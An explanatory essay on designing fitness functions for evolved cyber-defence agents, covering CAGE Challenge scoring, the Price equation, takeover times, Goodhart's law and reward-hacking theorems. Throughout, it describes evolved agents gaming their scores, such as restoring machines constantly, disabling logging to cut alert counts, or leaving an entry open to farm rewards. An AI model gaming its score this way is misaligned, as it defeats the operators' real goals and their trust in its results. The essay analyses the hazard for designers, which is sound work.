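# Fitness functions for evolved cyber-defence agents, and how selection departs from what operators want

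## How a cyber-defence agent is evolved, and what the score decides

A cyber-defence agent is a program that watches a computer network for attackers and acts against them without waiting for a person to approve each step. Vanderbilt University's project description, *Neurosymbolic Autonomous Agents for Cyber-defense*, lists its tasks as detecting attacks, isolating compromised components, resetting them to a known secure state and switching to backup configurations. Some agents also place decoys, which are fake services that slow an intruder down and reveal the intruder's presence. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), based on a literature review and 23 interviews, found no such system in operational use as of June 2023.

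Most researchers train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to small rewards and penalties. A smaller group evolves them. A computer generates a population of candidate defenders, tests each one against simulated attacks, scores it, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats the process. The fitness function is the rule that determines the score. The operators, who are responsible for the network, have to express what they want through that rule.

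### The evolutionary loop

Before a defender can be evolved, a designer has to represent it as data. The simplest way is a table. In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a table with a row for each situation the agent can recognise (such as "this machine looks suspicious") and a column for each action. Each cell gives the probability of taking that action in that situation. In one version, every cell is set to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the program then rescales each row so that its probabilities add up to one.

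The same researchers also evolve program code. Here each candidate is a list of whole numbers, which a grammar (a set of rules for building legal statements) turns into a short Python function. For example, the grammar can produce an instruction to restore a host if it has more than two connections.

Other encodings start from more human knowledge. *Discovering Blue Team Solutions for an Autonomous Cyber Operations Challenge* (Wang, 2025) uses an evolutionary search to tune how hand-written defensive rules select actions. The rules are based on knowledge of the network's layout and the likely attack routes. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) uses behaviour trees, a structure familiar from robotics and video games. The leaves of a behaviour tree are checks and actions. At every time step the program runs through the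 tree from the root, and the inner nodes determine which branch comes next, depending on whether the last one succeeded.

Evolution can only produce defences that the encoding can express, so it cannot find one that needs an observation the grammar lacks. Hemberg and colleagues got better scores after adding three observations to their original two.

The first candidates are usually generated at random. A program called the evaluator runs each one in a simulated network under attack and computes its fitness. Selection then picks the parents. Hemberg and colleagues used tournaments of size two, in which the program draws two candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher fitness. A larger tournament would increase the selection pressure, meaning that it would favour high scorers more strongly. Mutation changes some of a parent's numbers at random. Crossover cuts two parents' lists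 of numbers at one point and joins the front of one to the back of the other. The children go to the evaluator, and the cycle repeats.

Their runs are small because the simulator needs a lot of computation. Each run has ten candidates and at least 20 generations, with a 50% chance each of mutation and crossover. The best candidate in each generation survives unchanged. A game lasts 75 steps, and the evaluator plays two games per candidate, so the shortest run against a fixed attacker takes about 400 games. *CyberEvolver* (2026) applies the same loop to much larger objects, agents built on language models, though for attack exercises rather than defence.

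However the defenders are encoded, the tournament compares only their two scores. The program treats defenders with the same score as equals, even if one got its score by cutting off the payroll department.

### Cyber gyms, and why anyone tries evolution in them

The trials take place in a cyber gym because running hundreds of random programs on a working network would be too risky. Lohn and colleagues explain that a gym takes an action from the agent, simulates the result, and returns new observations and a reward. This common format lets people who understand networks build the simulation while people who understand learning algorithms build the agents.

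Gyms vary widely in how much they simulate. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) contrasts YAWNING-TITAN, which reduces the network to an abstract graph and the attacker to a set of probabilities, with PrimAITE, which adds key network characteristics, background users and more realistic attack techniques. Lohn and colleagues single out CybORG, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, because it is openly available and designed for defence. The CAGE Challenges use CybORG. They are a series of public competitions from The Technical Cooperation Programme (TTCP), whose members are the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, the first three date from August 2021, April 2022 and September 2022. The fourth, in 2024, requires five defenders that work as a team.

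Gym designers name agents by colour: blue agents defend, red agents attack, and green agents represent ordinary users. In CAGE Challenge 4, green agents do local work or use services at random, and occasionally one opens a phishing email and lets red in. Blue loses points when a green agent cannot do its work, whichever side caused the failure. A gym without green agents has no simulated users, so its score can reflect disruption to users only indirectly, for instance by penalising disruptive actions.

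Reinforcement learning dominates these gyms, but there are also reasons to use evolution. *EC Approaches for National Security* (Tauritz, 2019) classes evolutionary algorithms as black-box search, which uses the results of earlier trials but no explicit knowledge of the problem. Evolutionary algorithms can therefore evolve anything that can be run and scored, including rules that an analyst can read. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) adds a reason specific to security. Real attackers adapt, and evolution can adapt attackers and defenders to each other in simulation before a real attack.

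Reinforcement learning also has little to learn from when an adversary takes many actions over a long period without detection, as *Neuroevolution for Autonomous Cyber Defense* points out. It is less clear that evolution copes better. Scoring the whole trial avoids having to trace a loss back to the step that caused it, but it also discards any information about which step that was.

Wang's defender is some evidence that the approach can compete. It took second place on the official leaderboard of CAGE Challenge 2, among 16 solutions that used deep learning. It is hard to say how much of that success came from evolution, because the rules contain so much hand-coded knowledge of the network.

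### Fitness and reward

In reinforcement learning, the gym gives the defender a reward or penalty at every step. Potteiger and colleagues list the penalties for CAGE Challenge 2. For each step that the attacker has access to a machine, the defender loses 0.1 for almost every user machine or operational host and 1 for each enterprise or operational server. It also loses 1 for restoring a machine, and 10 for each step in which the attacker disrupts the operational server. The learner adjusts as it receives these scores, so actions that tend to precede losses become less likely.

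Fitness is one number for a whole trial, and evolution uses it only to choose which candidates to copy. A defender that loses 10 points in one step therefore has the same fitness as one that loses 1 point in each of ten steps.

A researcher can simply add up the step rewards and use the sum as the fitness, as Hemberg and colleagues do with the gym's rewards. The competition's final score is also a sum. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), it adds up all rewards against three attackers, at game lengths of 30, 50 and 100 steps.

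So some evidence from reinforcement learning also applies to evolution. If a reinforcement learner finds a way to earn a high total reward without helping the network, an evolved agent that behaved the same way would earn the same high fitness. *CybORG++* (2024) reports bugs in the CAGE Challenge 2 version of CybORG, including a decoy that the code treated as a different decoy, and suggests that these bugs influenced defenders' strategies. An evolved defender scored by that code would face the same bugs.

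Evidence about the course of learning applies less well from reinforcement learning to evolution. How soon a reinforcement learner finds a loophole, or whether extra rewards along the way help it, depends on step-by-step adjustment, which evolution does not do. A dense score, with many small rewards, affects evolution only through its total. Many reinforcement learners also discount later rewards, so a loss at step 90 counts less than the same loss at step 5. A discounted score can therefore rank two behaviours in the opposite order from a plain sum.

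### An invented example

The following case is invented, and its numbers are chosen for convenience. Suppose the operators define fitness as the negative of the number of compromised host-steps. A compromised host-step is one machine under the attacker's control for one step of the simulation. This is a reasonable first attempt to turn "keep attackers out" into a score.

Agent A restores machines constantly, whether or not anything is wrong with them. The attacker never controls a machine, so A has 0 compromised host-steps, but machines are out of service so often that 40% of legitimate requests fail. Agent B waits for signs of trouble before it acts. It has 30 compromised host-steps, and 2% of requests fail.

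A's fitness is 0 and B's is −30, so A beats B in every tournament where they meet. The operators want B, because A's network turns away two requests in five, which is much of the damage a denial-of-service attacker would hope to cause.

More generations would not fix this, because 0 is the highest fitness the formula allows and no later defender can beat A. If mutation produced a variant of A that restored less often, still kept the attacker out, and failed only 25% of requests, it would also score 0, and chance would decide whether it spread or died out. A variant that served every user but lost even one host-step to the attacker would score below A. The formula also counts every host equally, so B's 30 host-steps could mean that the attacker held an idle laptop for 30 steps or that it held the main database for 30 steps.

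Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, in *Challenges in cybersecurity*, list the efficient running of legitimate applications among the things a defence must not sacrifice, just as the immune system must leave the body's other functions alone. CAGE Challenge 2 partly accounts for this by penalising each restore. In results reproduced in *Beyond CAGE*, a baseline defender whose only action is to restore does much worse than one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, presumably partly because of this penalty. In the invented case, a large enough penalty for failed requests would likewise put B ahead of A, though deciding how large it should be is a separate problem.

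### From immune systems to behaviour trees

Researchers have borrowed ideas from biology for computer security since the 1990s. Early intrusion detectors compared activity on a machine with a database of known attacks. Schrom and colleagues describe a 1996 system, modelled on the vertebrate immune system, that instead learned what normal behaviour looked like and responded to departures from it. Further designs in 2000 copied more of the immune system's mechanisms, largely to reduce false alarms.

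Crosbie and Spafford (1994), in *Defending a Computer System using Autonomous Agents*, proposed to evolve detectors with genetic programming, which applies evolution to executable programs. Each agent would be a tiny program with one narrow job, such as raising a suspicion when a packet arrives that carries another machine's address. The system would alert a person only once enough agents had broadcast suspicions. To train the agents, an operator would show them intrusive and harmless traffic and tell them how close their behaviour came to what the operator wanted. This puts the operator's judgement directly into the score, but it would be very slow if every candidate in every generation needed a verdict. Later projects mostly used a simulator for scoring.

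RIVALS, the framework that O'Reilly and colleagues describe, is one of these. It evolves attackers and defenders together, so that each side's fitness depends on the other, an arrangement called coevolution. Its purpose is to show network designers what could happen to them, and its three applications use rather different scores:

- DIFFRACTED has a peer-to-peer network under denial-of-service attack. The defender's aims are to complete the network's mission and to spend few resources doing it.
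- AVAIL has malware spreading through a network that the defender has divided into segments. Fitness depends on how long the mission is delayed.
- DARK-HORSE has an intruder scanning a network full of decoys. Fitness combines how quickly the defender detects the scan, how often it does so, how long the scan takes, and how many real machines the intruder finds.

Mission delay seems the closest of these to what operators care about. An infection counts against the defender only if it delays the mission. Cleaning up machines also takes mission time, so a defender that cleans as eagerly as Agent A ought to score worse for it. Detection speed is less closely tied to what operators care about, because a fast alarm helps only if somebody acts on it.

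Potteiger and colleagues used evolution for one part of a complete defender, the structure of its behaviour tree. To score trees cheaply they built an abstract game, Cyber-Firefighter, in which the attacker is a fire spreading through a random network of ten nodes. At each step the defender can deploy a drone (a detector), activate a drone to see the nodes around it, or place retardant on a visible node so that it cannot burn down. The fitness of a tree is

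F = a·V − b·S − c·B

where V is the number of visible nodes, S is the number of behaviours in the tree, B is the number of fully burnt nodes summed over all time steps, and a, b and c are weights.

B measures the same thing as compromised host-steps in the invented example. S favours compact trees. V is a proxy, because the game's stated objective is to limit the number of burnt nodes and seeing more of the network is a means to that. The score does not penalise the use of retardant. In the move to CybORG, placing retardant becomes removing malware or restoring a machine, so the training game did not penalise the kind of harm Agent A causes. The defender can take only one action per step, which limits the effect of this omission, and the CAGE rewards used in the next stage of training did penalise restores.

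The evolutionary runs started from 16 trees plus a simple baseline and lasted 200 generations. The best tree scored −19.45, the same as a tree that experts had built by hand.

The paper's headline 39% improvement comes from training done after evolution had fixed the tree. Potteiger and colleagues trained the action-choosing parts by reinforcement learning, and trained another part on labelled examples to detect when the attacker changes strategy. Against an attacker that does change strategy, the full agent averaged −19.56 in CAGE Challenge 2, and a version that kept its first guess about the strategy averaged −32.03. (The similarity to −19.45 is a coincidence, as the scales are unrelated.) Both versions used the same evolved tree, so the improvement comes from the trained switching component and is not evidence that the fitness function was good.

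## What selection favours when the score and the goal differ

In the invented example, the operators wanted Agent B, but Agent A won every tournament. Most scores match the goal better than that, though still only in part. A designer would like to know how much a gain in score advances the goal and what else changes with it, and evolutionary biology has an equation for this.

### The Price equation

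George Price meant his equation for selection in general, not only for genes, so it covers programs too. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

w̄·Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

- z is any property that somebody could measure in a candidate, such as the share of user requests that fail under it. z̄ is the population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
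- w is the number of offspring a candidate leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Biologists call w "fitness". In artificial evolution that word means the score, which affects w through the selection rule.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if candidates with a high z leave more offspring than average, and negative if they leave fewer.
- E(w·Δz) covers changes between parent and child. Here Δz is the average z of a candidate's offspring minus its own z, and E is the average over the population. Exact copying makes this term zero. Mutation and crossover usually do not.

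In a population that is half A and half B, B wins a tournament of two only if both draws are B, which happens a quarter of the time. A therefore makes up three quarters of the next generation, and each A leaves 1.5 offspring on average while each B leaves 0.5. The share of failed requests, z, is 40% for A and 2% for B, so its average starts at 21%. The covariance between z and the number of offspring is 9.5 percentage points, which raises the average to 30.5% in the next generation.

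The score has no term for failed requests. They rise because the defenders that cause them also leave more offspring. (If mutation made A's children fail one point fewer than A, the parent-child term would be −0.75 points and the rise would be 8.75.)

The same arithmetic holds if z is a defender's true value to the operators, however they would judge it. Selection improves that value only to the extent that it covaries with the number of offspring, and so with the score. Any other trait that covaries with the score also changes, whether or not the operators want it to.

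Frank quotes two criticisms of the Price equation: Nowak and Highfield call it the equivalent of a tautology, and van Veelen and colleagues liken it to a footballer's advice to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is an identity, but replies that splitting total change into selection and everything else makes selection easier to reason about. The equation cannot predict where a run will end, because the covariance changes every generation and someone has to measure or model it again each time. But it does show that selection cannot be relied on to steadily improve something the score does not track.

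### How much of the gain reaches the goal

If a designer copies the top 10% of a large population whose scores are normally distributed, the copied agents' scores average 1.755 standard deviations above the population mean. Breeders call this the selection intensity.

Suppose also that the correlation between score and true value is 0.7. The parents' true value is then 0.7 × 1.755, or about 1.23, standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.3, it is only 0.53 standard deviations above average, although the score rises as much as before.

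The rest of the gain in score comes from the part of the score that is unrelated to the true value. When the correlation between score and true value is 0.7, this unrelated part rises by 1.25 standard deviations, slightly more than the true value does. When the correlation is 0.3, it rises by 1.67. Traits that correlate negatively with the score get worse. For example, if service to users has a correlation of −0.2 with the score, it falls by 0.35 standard deviations in one generation.

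These figures rest on strong assumptions. Score and true value must be jointly normal, so that their relation stays linear into the tail, and children must inherit their parents' true value faithfully. The population must also be large, since the best of ten normal draws averages only 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Tournaments of two select much more gently, with an intensity of 0.56, so at a correlation of 0.7 the true value rises by about 0.39 standard deviations per generation. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* uses the statistics of ranked samples to predict selection pressure from tournament size.

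The gains also shrink as selection goes on. The top 10% have similar scores, so differences in score among them predict differences in true value less well. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.7 in the whole population falls to about 0.37 among the parents. Mutation adds new variation but may not restore the original correlation.

### How one exploit fills a population

The bell curve leaves out the most worrying case, a single candidate that earns an exceptional score without serving the goal. Goldberg and Deb work out how fast such a candidate spreads in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. In a tournament of size s, an ordinary candidate wins only if all s draws are ordinary. If Q is the share of ordinary candidates, their share in the next generation is therefore Q to the power s.

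Start with one exploit in a population of 100 and use tournaments of two. Q goes from 0.99 to 0.98 to 0.96, and the exploit's share roughly doubles each time while it is rare. After three generations it makes up about 8% of the population, after six about 47%, and after nine more than 99%. Goldberg and Deb's approximation for the takeover time, the number of generations until the best candidate fills all but one place, is

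t = (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

where n is the population size. With n = 100 and s = 2, this gives 8.8 generations. Tournaments of four halve it. A larger population gives little protection, because with 10,000 candidates the takeover still needs only 16 or 17 generations.

The size of the exploit's advantage does not appear in the formula, because a tournament depends only on which score is higher. The size does matter in older schemes that copy candidates in proportion to their scores. For those schemes, Goldberg and Deb's solution implies that a candidate scoring 1% above all the others would take about 920 generations to fill a population of 100, compared with nine under tournaments of two.

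Their calculation covers only selection, starting from one copy of the best candidate. One way real runs differ is that this copy can die out by chance. In a population of 100 with tournaments of two, there is about a 13% chance that no tournament includes it, so Rudolph calculates the probability of takeover as well as the time it takes. Hemberg and colleagues' runs remove this risk by copying the best candidate into the next generation unchanged.

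Mutation and crossover can also break the exploit. Goldberg and Deb multiply the growth from selection by the share of copies that survive. Selection by tournaments of two at first doubles the number of copies, so an exploit that breaks in more than half of them will not spread. An exploit that needs many exact settings may therefore fail, but one as simple as "restore whenever possible" probably will not.

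Exploits can accumulate under selection in a way that lucky scores cannot, because offspring inherit exploits but not luck. Suppose a defender scores well in its two games because the simulated attacker happened to make poor choices. Its offspring play new games and have only average luck. In the Price equation, with z as luck, the covariance is positive but the parent-child term cancels it. For an exploit, the parent-child term is near zero, so the whole effect of selection remains. More games per candidate would reduce the error from luck, but would only measure the exploit's effect on the score more accurately.

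Chance also affects traits that have no effect on the score. Candidates with equal scores leave unequal numbers of offspring at random, which biologists call genetic drift. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies drift under several selection schemes, including tournaments, and proposes a "noise takeover time" as one measure of it. The variants of Agent A that tied at 0 would drift in this way.

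### Goodhart's law

These problems are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They include evolution among the selection pressures that can trigger these mechanisms. The defence examples below are invented.

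Regressional failure occurs with every imperfect measure, because selecting on the measure also selects on its error. The defender with the best average over two games is probably both good and lucky, so operators should expect it to perform worse than its score suggests. If the error is independent, normally distributed noise, more selection still improves the true value, but by less than it improves the score.

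In extremal failure, selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Suppose that among ordinary defenders, those that restore more machines have healthier networks. Evolution could then push the restore rate far beyond anything in the original data. The designer may have fitted a straight line when each additional restore does more harm than the last, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Or the system may work differently past some point, as when so many login servers are restarting that nobody can log in, which they call a change in regime. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply and often without warning.

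Causal failure occurs when an action changes the measure, or something between it and the goal, in a way that breaks the link between the two. Intrusions cause log entries, and log entries cause alerts, so a low alert count normally suggests few intrusions. A defender that switches off logging lowers the count without removing the intruder. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the person using the measure takes the action. Here the evolved defender takes it, so the case is close to their adversarial category.

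Adversarial failure involves another agent with its own goals. If an attacker learns that a defender isolates any machine that sends suspicious traffic, the attacker can forge such traffic from the payroll server, and the defender then causes an outage by isolating the server. Manheim and Garrabrant also class the "cobra effect" as adversarial failure. It is named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Similarly, a defender scored on each intruder it removes might leave a way into the network open. This could evolve without any intention to cheat if candidates that happened to leave it open removed more intruders and left more offspring.

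*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of these categories, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional kind does not seem to be what Goodhart was describing. The labels are useful to someone designing a score mainly because the problems they name have different remedies. For example, running more test games reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it does nothing about a defender that has switched off its logs.

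Further selection can stop helping or do harm, depending on how large the errors can get. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the shape of the tail of the gap between goal and measure. They call the law weak if over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful. Gaps with long tails, where very large errors are less rare, favour the strong form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence and adds a benign case.

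A small calculation illustrates a harmful difference between score and goal. In a population of 1,000 defenders, score and true value have a correlation of 0.7. An exploit with the top score and a true value of −5 standard deviations replaces one of the defenders. Each generation, selection keeps the top 10% by score and makes ten exact copies of each.

| Generation | Copies of the exploit | Average true value |
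|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 100 | about 1.2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | −5 |

An operator who checked the average after two generations would have found that the score was working.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy can be simpler than the real goal yet never make selection favour a worse agent. They call a pair of reward functions, one for the true goal and one for the proxy, hackable if some policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true goal. Agents A and B show that the score in the invented example is hackable.

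Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is safe, because no choice of rooms can score higher on it while being worth less. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Whether leaving out detail is harmless depends on the rooms' actual values. A proxy that counts the rooms equally is safe if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3.

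The main theorem shows that if the available policies include some policy together with every small variation of its action probabilities, a proxy can be unhackable only if it is constant, the true goal is constant, or the two rank all the policies identically. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has straight, parallel contours in the space of policies. If the contours of the two functions point in different directions, then any policy that can be varied in every direction has a small change that raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not avoid this, because that set also contains policies that can be varied in every direction.

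The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A sum of step rewards in a cyber gym fits these assumptions fairly well. The fitness function that Potteiger and colleagues used does not quite fit, because one of its terms counts the parts of the behaviour tree, regardless of events in the game. The definition of hackability still applies to such a score, but the proof does not cover it.

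Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. The table encoding in which Hemberg and colleagues allow only four values per cell gives a finite set of policies, so an unhackable proxy should exist for it. But the theorem gives no reason to think that the operators' proxy is unhackable, and to check, a designer would need to know how the true goal ranks the defenders.

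Restricting the defender to a finite set of policies offers even less protection against errors in the simulator than against errors in the score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same kind of definition to two models of how the world responds to actions. The pair is exploitable if one policy does better than another under the first model but worse under the second. Where policies can vary freely, exploitation is again essentially unavoidable. For finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe simulator. A defender could therefore win in the simulator and lose on the real network even if the score expressed the goal perfectly. The paper also gives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent plans, within which any reversal stays below a chosen size.

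All of this uses a very strict test, under which one reversed pair anywhere makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find it. The test is also symmetric, so it counts excellent defenders with terrible scores, even though selection is unlikely to keep them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both points and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test closer to what operators would want to know. It starts from a base policy, such as the defence already in use, and requires only that the proxy and true reward correlate under that policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising for the proxy and getting a policy that does worse on the true reward than the base policy. A somewhat wasteful defender is therefore acceptable if it still improves on the defence it replaced. Designers can also hope to pass this looser test, and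 *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxies do, under its assumptions.

### Goals left out of the score

Operators care about more things than they can measure, so most scores leave something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models what happens to the things left out. In the model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The proxy score rewards only some of these attributes, and an optimiser maximises it.

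If the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further.

That need not be a disaster, because the gains could outweigh the losses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem says that disaster follows, roughly, when any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. Diminishing returns or rising costs are typically enough to meet the first condition. People's utility then ends below any given level, provided the missing attribute can fall low enough.

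Their example is a content-recommendation system with four attributes, where utility is the sum of the attributes and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The same arithmetic applies to a network whose attributes are intrusions prevented, data protected, users served and staff time saved, each with a minimum of zero. Suppose the proxy counts only the first two, and the network starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16. As the search shifts resources evenly toward the first two attributes, the proxy rises throughout. Utility rises to 20, the best possible, at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls to about 14 near (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), which is worse than at the start.

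The model's assumption of trade-offs fits cyber defence, since a machine cannot serve users while it is being restored. But the model also assumes that the proxy can always reward more of what it counts, and some scores have a ceiling. Agent A's score of 0 cannot rise, so it creates no selection pressure to push failed requests from 40% toward 100%. Service also cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage, although the network could still end up serving nobody.

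A score can also go wrong by rewarding an intermediate stage as well as the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn M again. If the proxy also gives M/20 for each time step at an intermediate stage, the agent with the highest average proxy reward stays at that stage forever. Similarly, a defender that earned a little for every time step it watched an intruder in a decoy might never evict the intruder.

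### Search that stops early

An obvious objection to these theorems is that nobody optimises that hard. Under both, a search can improve the proxy and stop before it does harm, and Skalse and colleagues name limited optimisation as one way to prevent hacking. They also report that Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies for nine reinforcement learning settings and saw reward hacking in five of them.

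Evolved defenders have so far come from very small searches. The smallest run that Hemberg and colleagues describe has ten candidates over 20 generations, or about 200 candidates in total. If candidates were drawn at random, 200 draws would find an exploit about 2% of the time if one candidate in 10,000 contained it, and about 87% of the time if one in 100 did. Offspring are not random draws, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a small search protects mainly against rare exploits, and less against behaviour that selection can build up gradually, such as restoring a little more often each generation. The takeover time for a population of ten is under five generations, so a 20-generation run gives an exploit plenty of time to spread once it appears.

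The protection also weakens as faster simulators make longer runs practical. Stopping at the right moment is difficult too, because the score keeps rising after the true value has started to fall. Skalse and colleagues point to reinforcement-learning experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a little optimisation can be safe if the proxy includes the attributes people care about most at the current margin, and if the optimiser never sacrifices an omitted attribute without gaining in an included one. Under these conditions, every rise in the proxy also raises true utility as long as the search stays close enough to its starting point. Beyond that region, somebody has to change the proxy or stop the search, so the search must move slowly enough for its supervisors to intervene. Evolution may not meet that condition,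 because a single mutation can turn a defender that restores suspicious machines into one that restores every machine.

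## Turning the operators' goal into numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result supports using a score that includes the things people care about most. For a defended network, there are at least six. A program can count something for each, but people who know the network still have to answer a question about each one.

| Aim | What a program can count | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
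| Few compromises | Machines under the attacker's control (simulator); intrusions that a sensor noticed (real log) | How much worse it is to lose one machine than another |
| Services that keep running | Requests that fail | Which services matter most, and when |
| Confidential data kept in | Transfers of files that somebody has labelled as sensitive | Which files those are, and what a leak would cost |
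| Few false alarms | Alerts with no attack behind them (simulator); alerts that an analyst has checked (real log) | How many alerts the staff can handle |
| Affordable repairs | Restores, and how long each one takes | What staff time and lost work are worth |
| Limits on what an agent may do unasked | Breaches of a written list of forbidden actions | What belongs on the list |

The evaluator in a cyber gym can count compromised host-steps exactly, because it can read from the simulation which machines the attacker controls. Nobody has that information on a working network, so the count is unknown once the agent is deployed. Failed requests are easier to count on a working network than in a gym, where a designer must first simulate users.

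Contests between human defenders need scores too. ISEAGE's *Competition Scoring Guide*, written for student teams, gives 20% of the marks to an automatic scanner that tries each required service every five minutes. Another 10% is for documentation, half of it for a guide that tells users how to reach the network. Unlike the scan, this part needs a person to judge whether the guide would help a user. ISEAGE's *Competition Rules* add a 75-point penalty each time a team damages a supplied service beyond recovery and needs a fresh copy.

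### From requirements to a score

Wilkerson and Tauritz (2010), in *Outlining a Practitioner’s Guide to Fitness Function Design*, give a procedure for people who have a specification but little experience of evolution. The designer splits the specification into requirements, each covering one aspect of a solution, and turns each requirement into one component of the score. Three questions shape the component:

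- **Does the requirement concern behaviour or structure?** Most concern behaviour. The term for tree size in Potteiger and colleagues' fitness function concerns structure, and a designer adds such a term to help the search, not because operators asked for it.
- **Can the evaluator check every case?** No evaluator can run every possible attack, so it has to use a sample. The designer then chooses how many attacks each candidate faces, how often to draw new ones, and whether all candidates face the same ones.
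- **Is the requirement yes-or-no, or a matter of degree?** A yes-or-no requirement gives selection almost nothing to work with, and the search becomes close to random. Wilkerson and Tauritz therefore convert every such requirement into a measure of how nearly a candidate meets it.

Turning a goal into a number can change the goal. Suppose operators want the attacker never to disrupt the main server, and the designer scores each defender by the number of steps before disruption in a 100-step game. One defender always delays disruption until step 60, so it scores 60. Another prevents disruption completely in half its games, scoring 100, and fails at step 10 in the rest, so it averages 55. The first defender ranks higher, even though it fails in every game and the second fails in only half.

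Wilkerson and Tauritz tested their guide by using evolution to repair faulty sorting programs. They scored two requirements: the output must be in order, and no item may be missing. Without the second, a program could raise its score by discarding items that were out of order. They multiplied the two scores, so losing half the items halved a program's total.

In 100 runs on one of the faults, this score led to a repair 96% of the time, compared with 43% for a version of another research group's score used in the same system. On another fault, the guide's score did worse, with 53% against 66%. The choice of score clearly matters, but sorting is an easy case because a sorted list has a definition anyone can check, and operators have no such definition of a well-defended network.

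### CAGE Challenge 2, term by term

CAGE Challenge 2 has a factory network in three parts. The first contains ordinary user machines, the second contains enterprise servers, and the third contains three operational hosts and the operational server that the factory depends on. Red starts with control of one user machine and tries to reach that server. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, combine the step penalties described earlier into one formula:

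R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i

- h is the number of hosts on which red has root access, meaning full administrative control. The formula subtracts one because blue cannot remove red from its starting machine.
- s is the number of servers on which red has root access.
- r is 1 if blue restores a machine in that step, and 0 otherwise.
- i is 1 if red disrupts the operational server in that step, and 0 otherwise.

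The formula improves on the invented example's score in two ways. It distinguishes an idle laptop from a main database, since Agent B would lose 3 points if its 30 host-steps were all on user machines and 30 if they were all on servers. It also penalises Agent A heavily. A defender that restored a machine at every step would lose 100 points in a 100-step game, before any penalty for red's activity. The submitted agents whose results Kiely and colleagues tabulate lost between about 11 and 68 points on average in games of that length.

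The weights also set trade-offs that an operator might not accept. One restore carries the same penalty as letting red control a user machine for ten steps. If red could not spread from that machine, restoring it in the last nine steps of a game would always lose more points than it saved. On a server, a restore makes up for its penalty after one step.

Decoys, analysis and the Remove action are free. Remove is a milder repair that works only before red has root access. A restore costs 1 point whether the machine is a busy server or a laptop that nobody is using. The formula has no term for stolen data, or for an intruder who has not yet gained root access. (*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) describes the same penalties differently, with a charge for any breach and a larger one for administrator access to a server.)

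The software does not always apply the scoring rule as written either. *CybORG++* reports that only certain types of exploit reliably trigger the penalty for a compromised host. Agents trained on that code could evolve to ignore the other types.

False alarms lower a defender's score only when they lead to a restore. Kiely and colleagues tested for needless restores with a red agent called Sleep, which never attacks. Almost all the submitted defenders scored a perfect 0 against it, which shows only that they restored nothing. Kiely and colleagues conclude that these defenders could recognise the absence of a threat, but a defender that did nothing would also score 0, and so would one that placed a decoy at every step.

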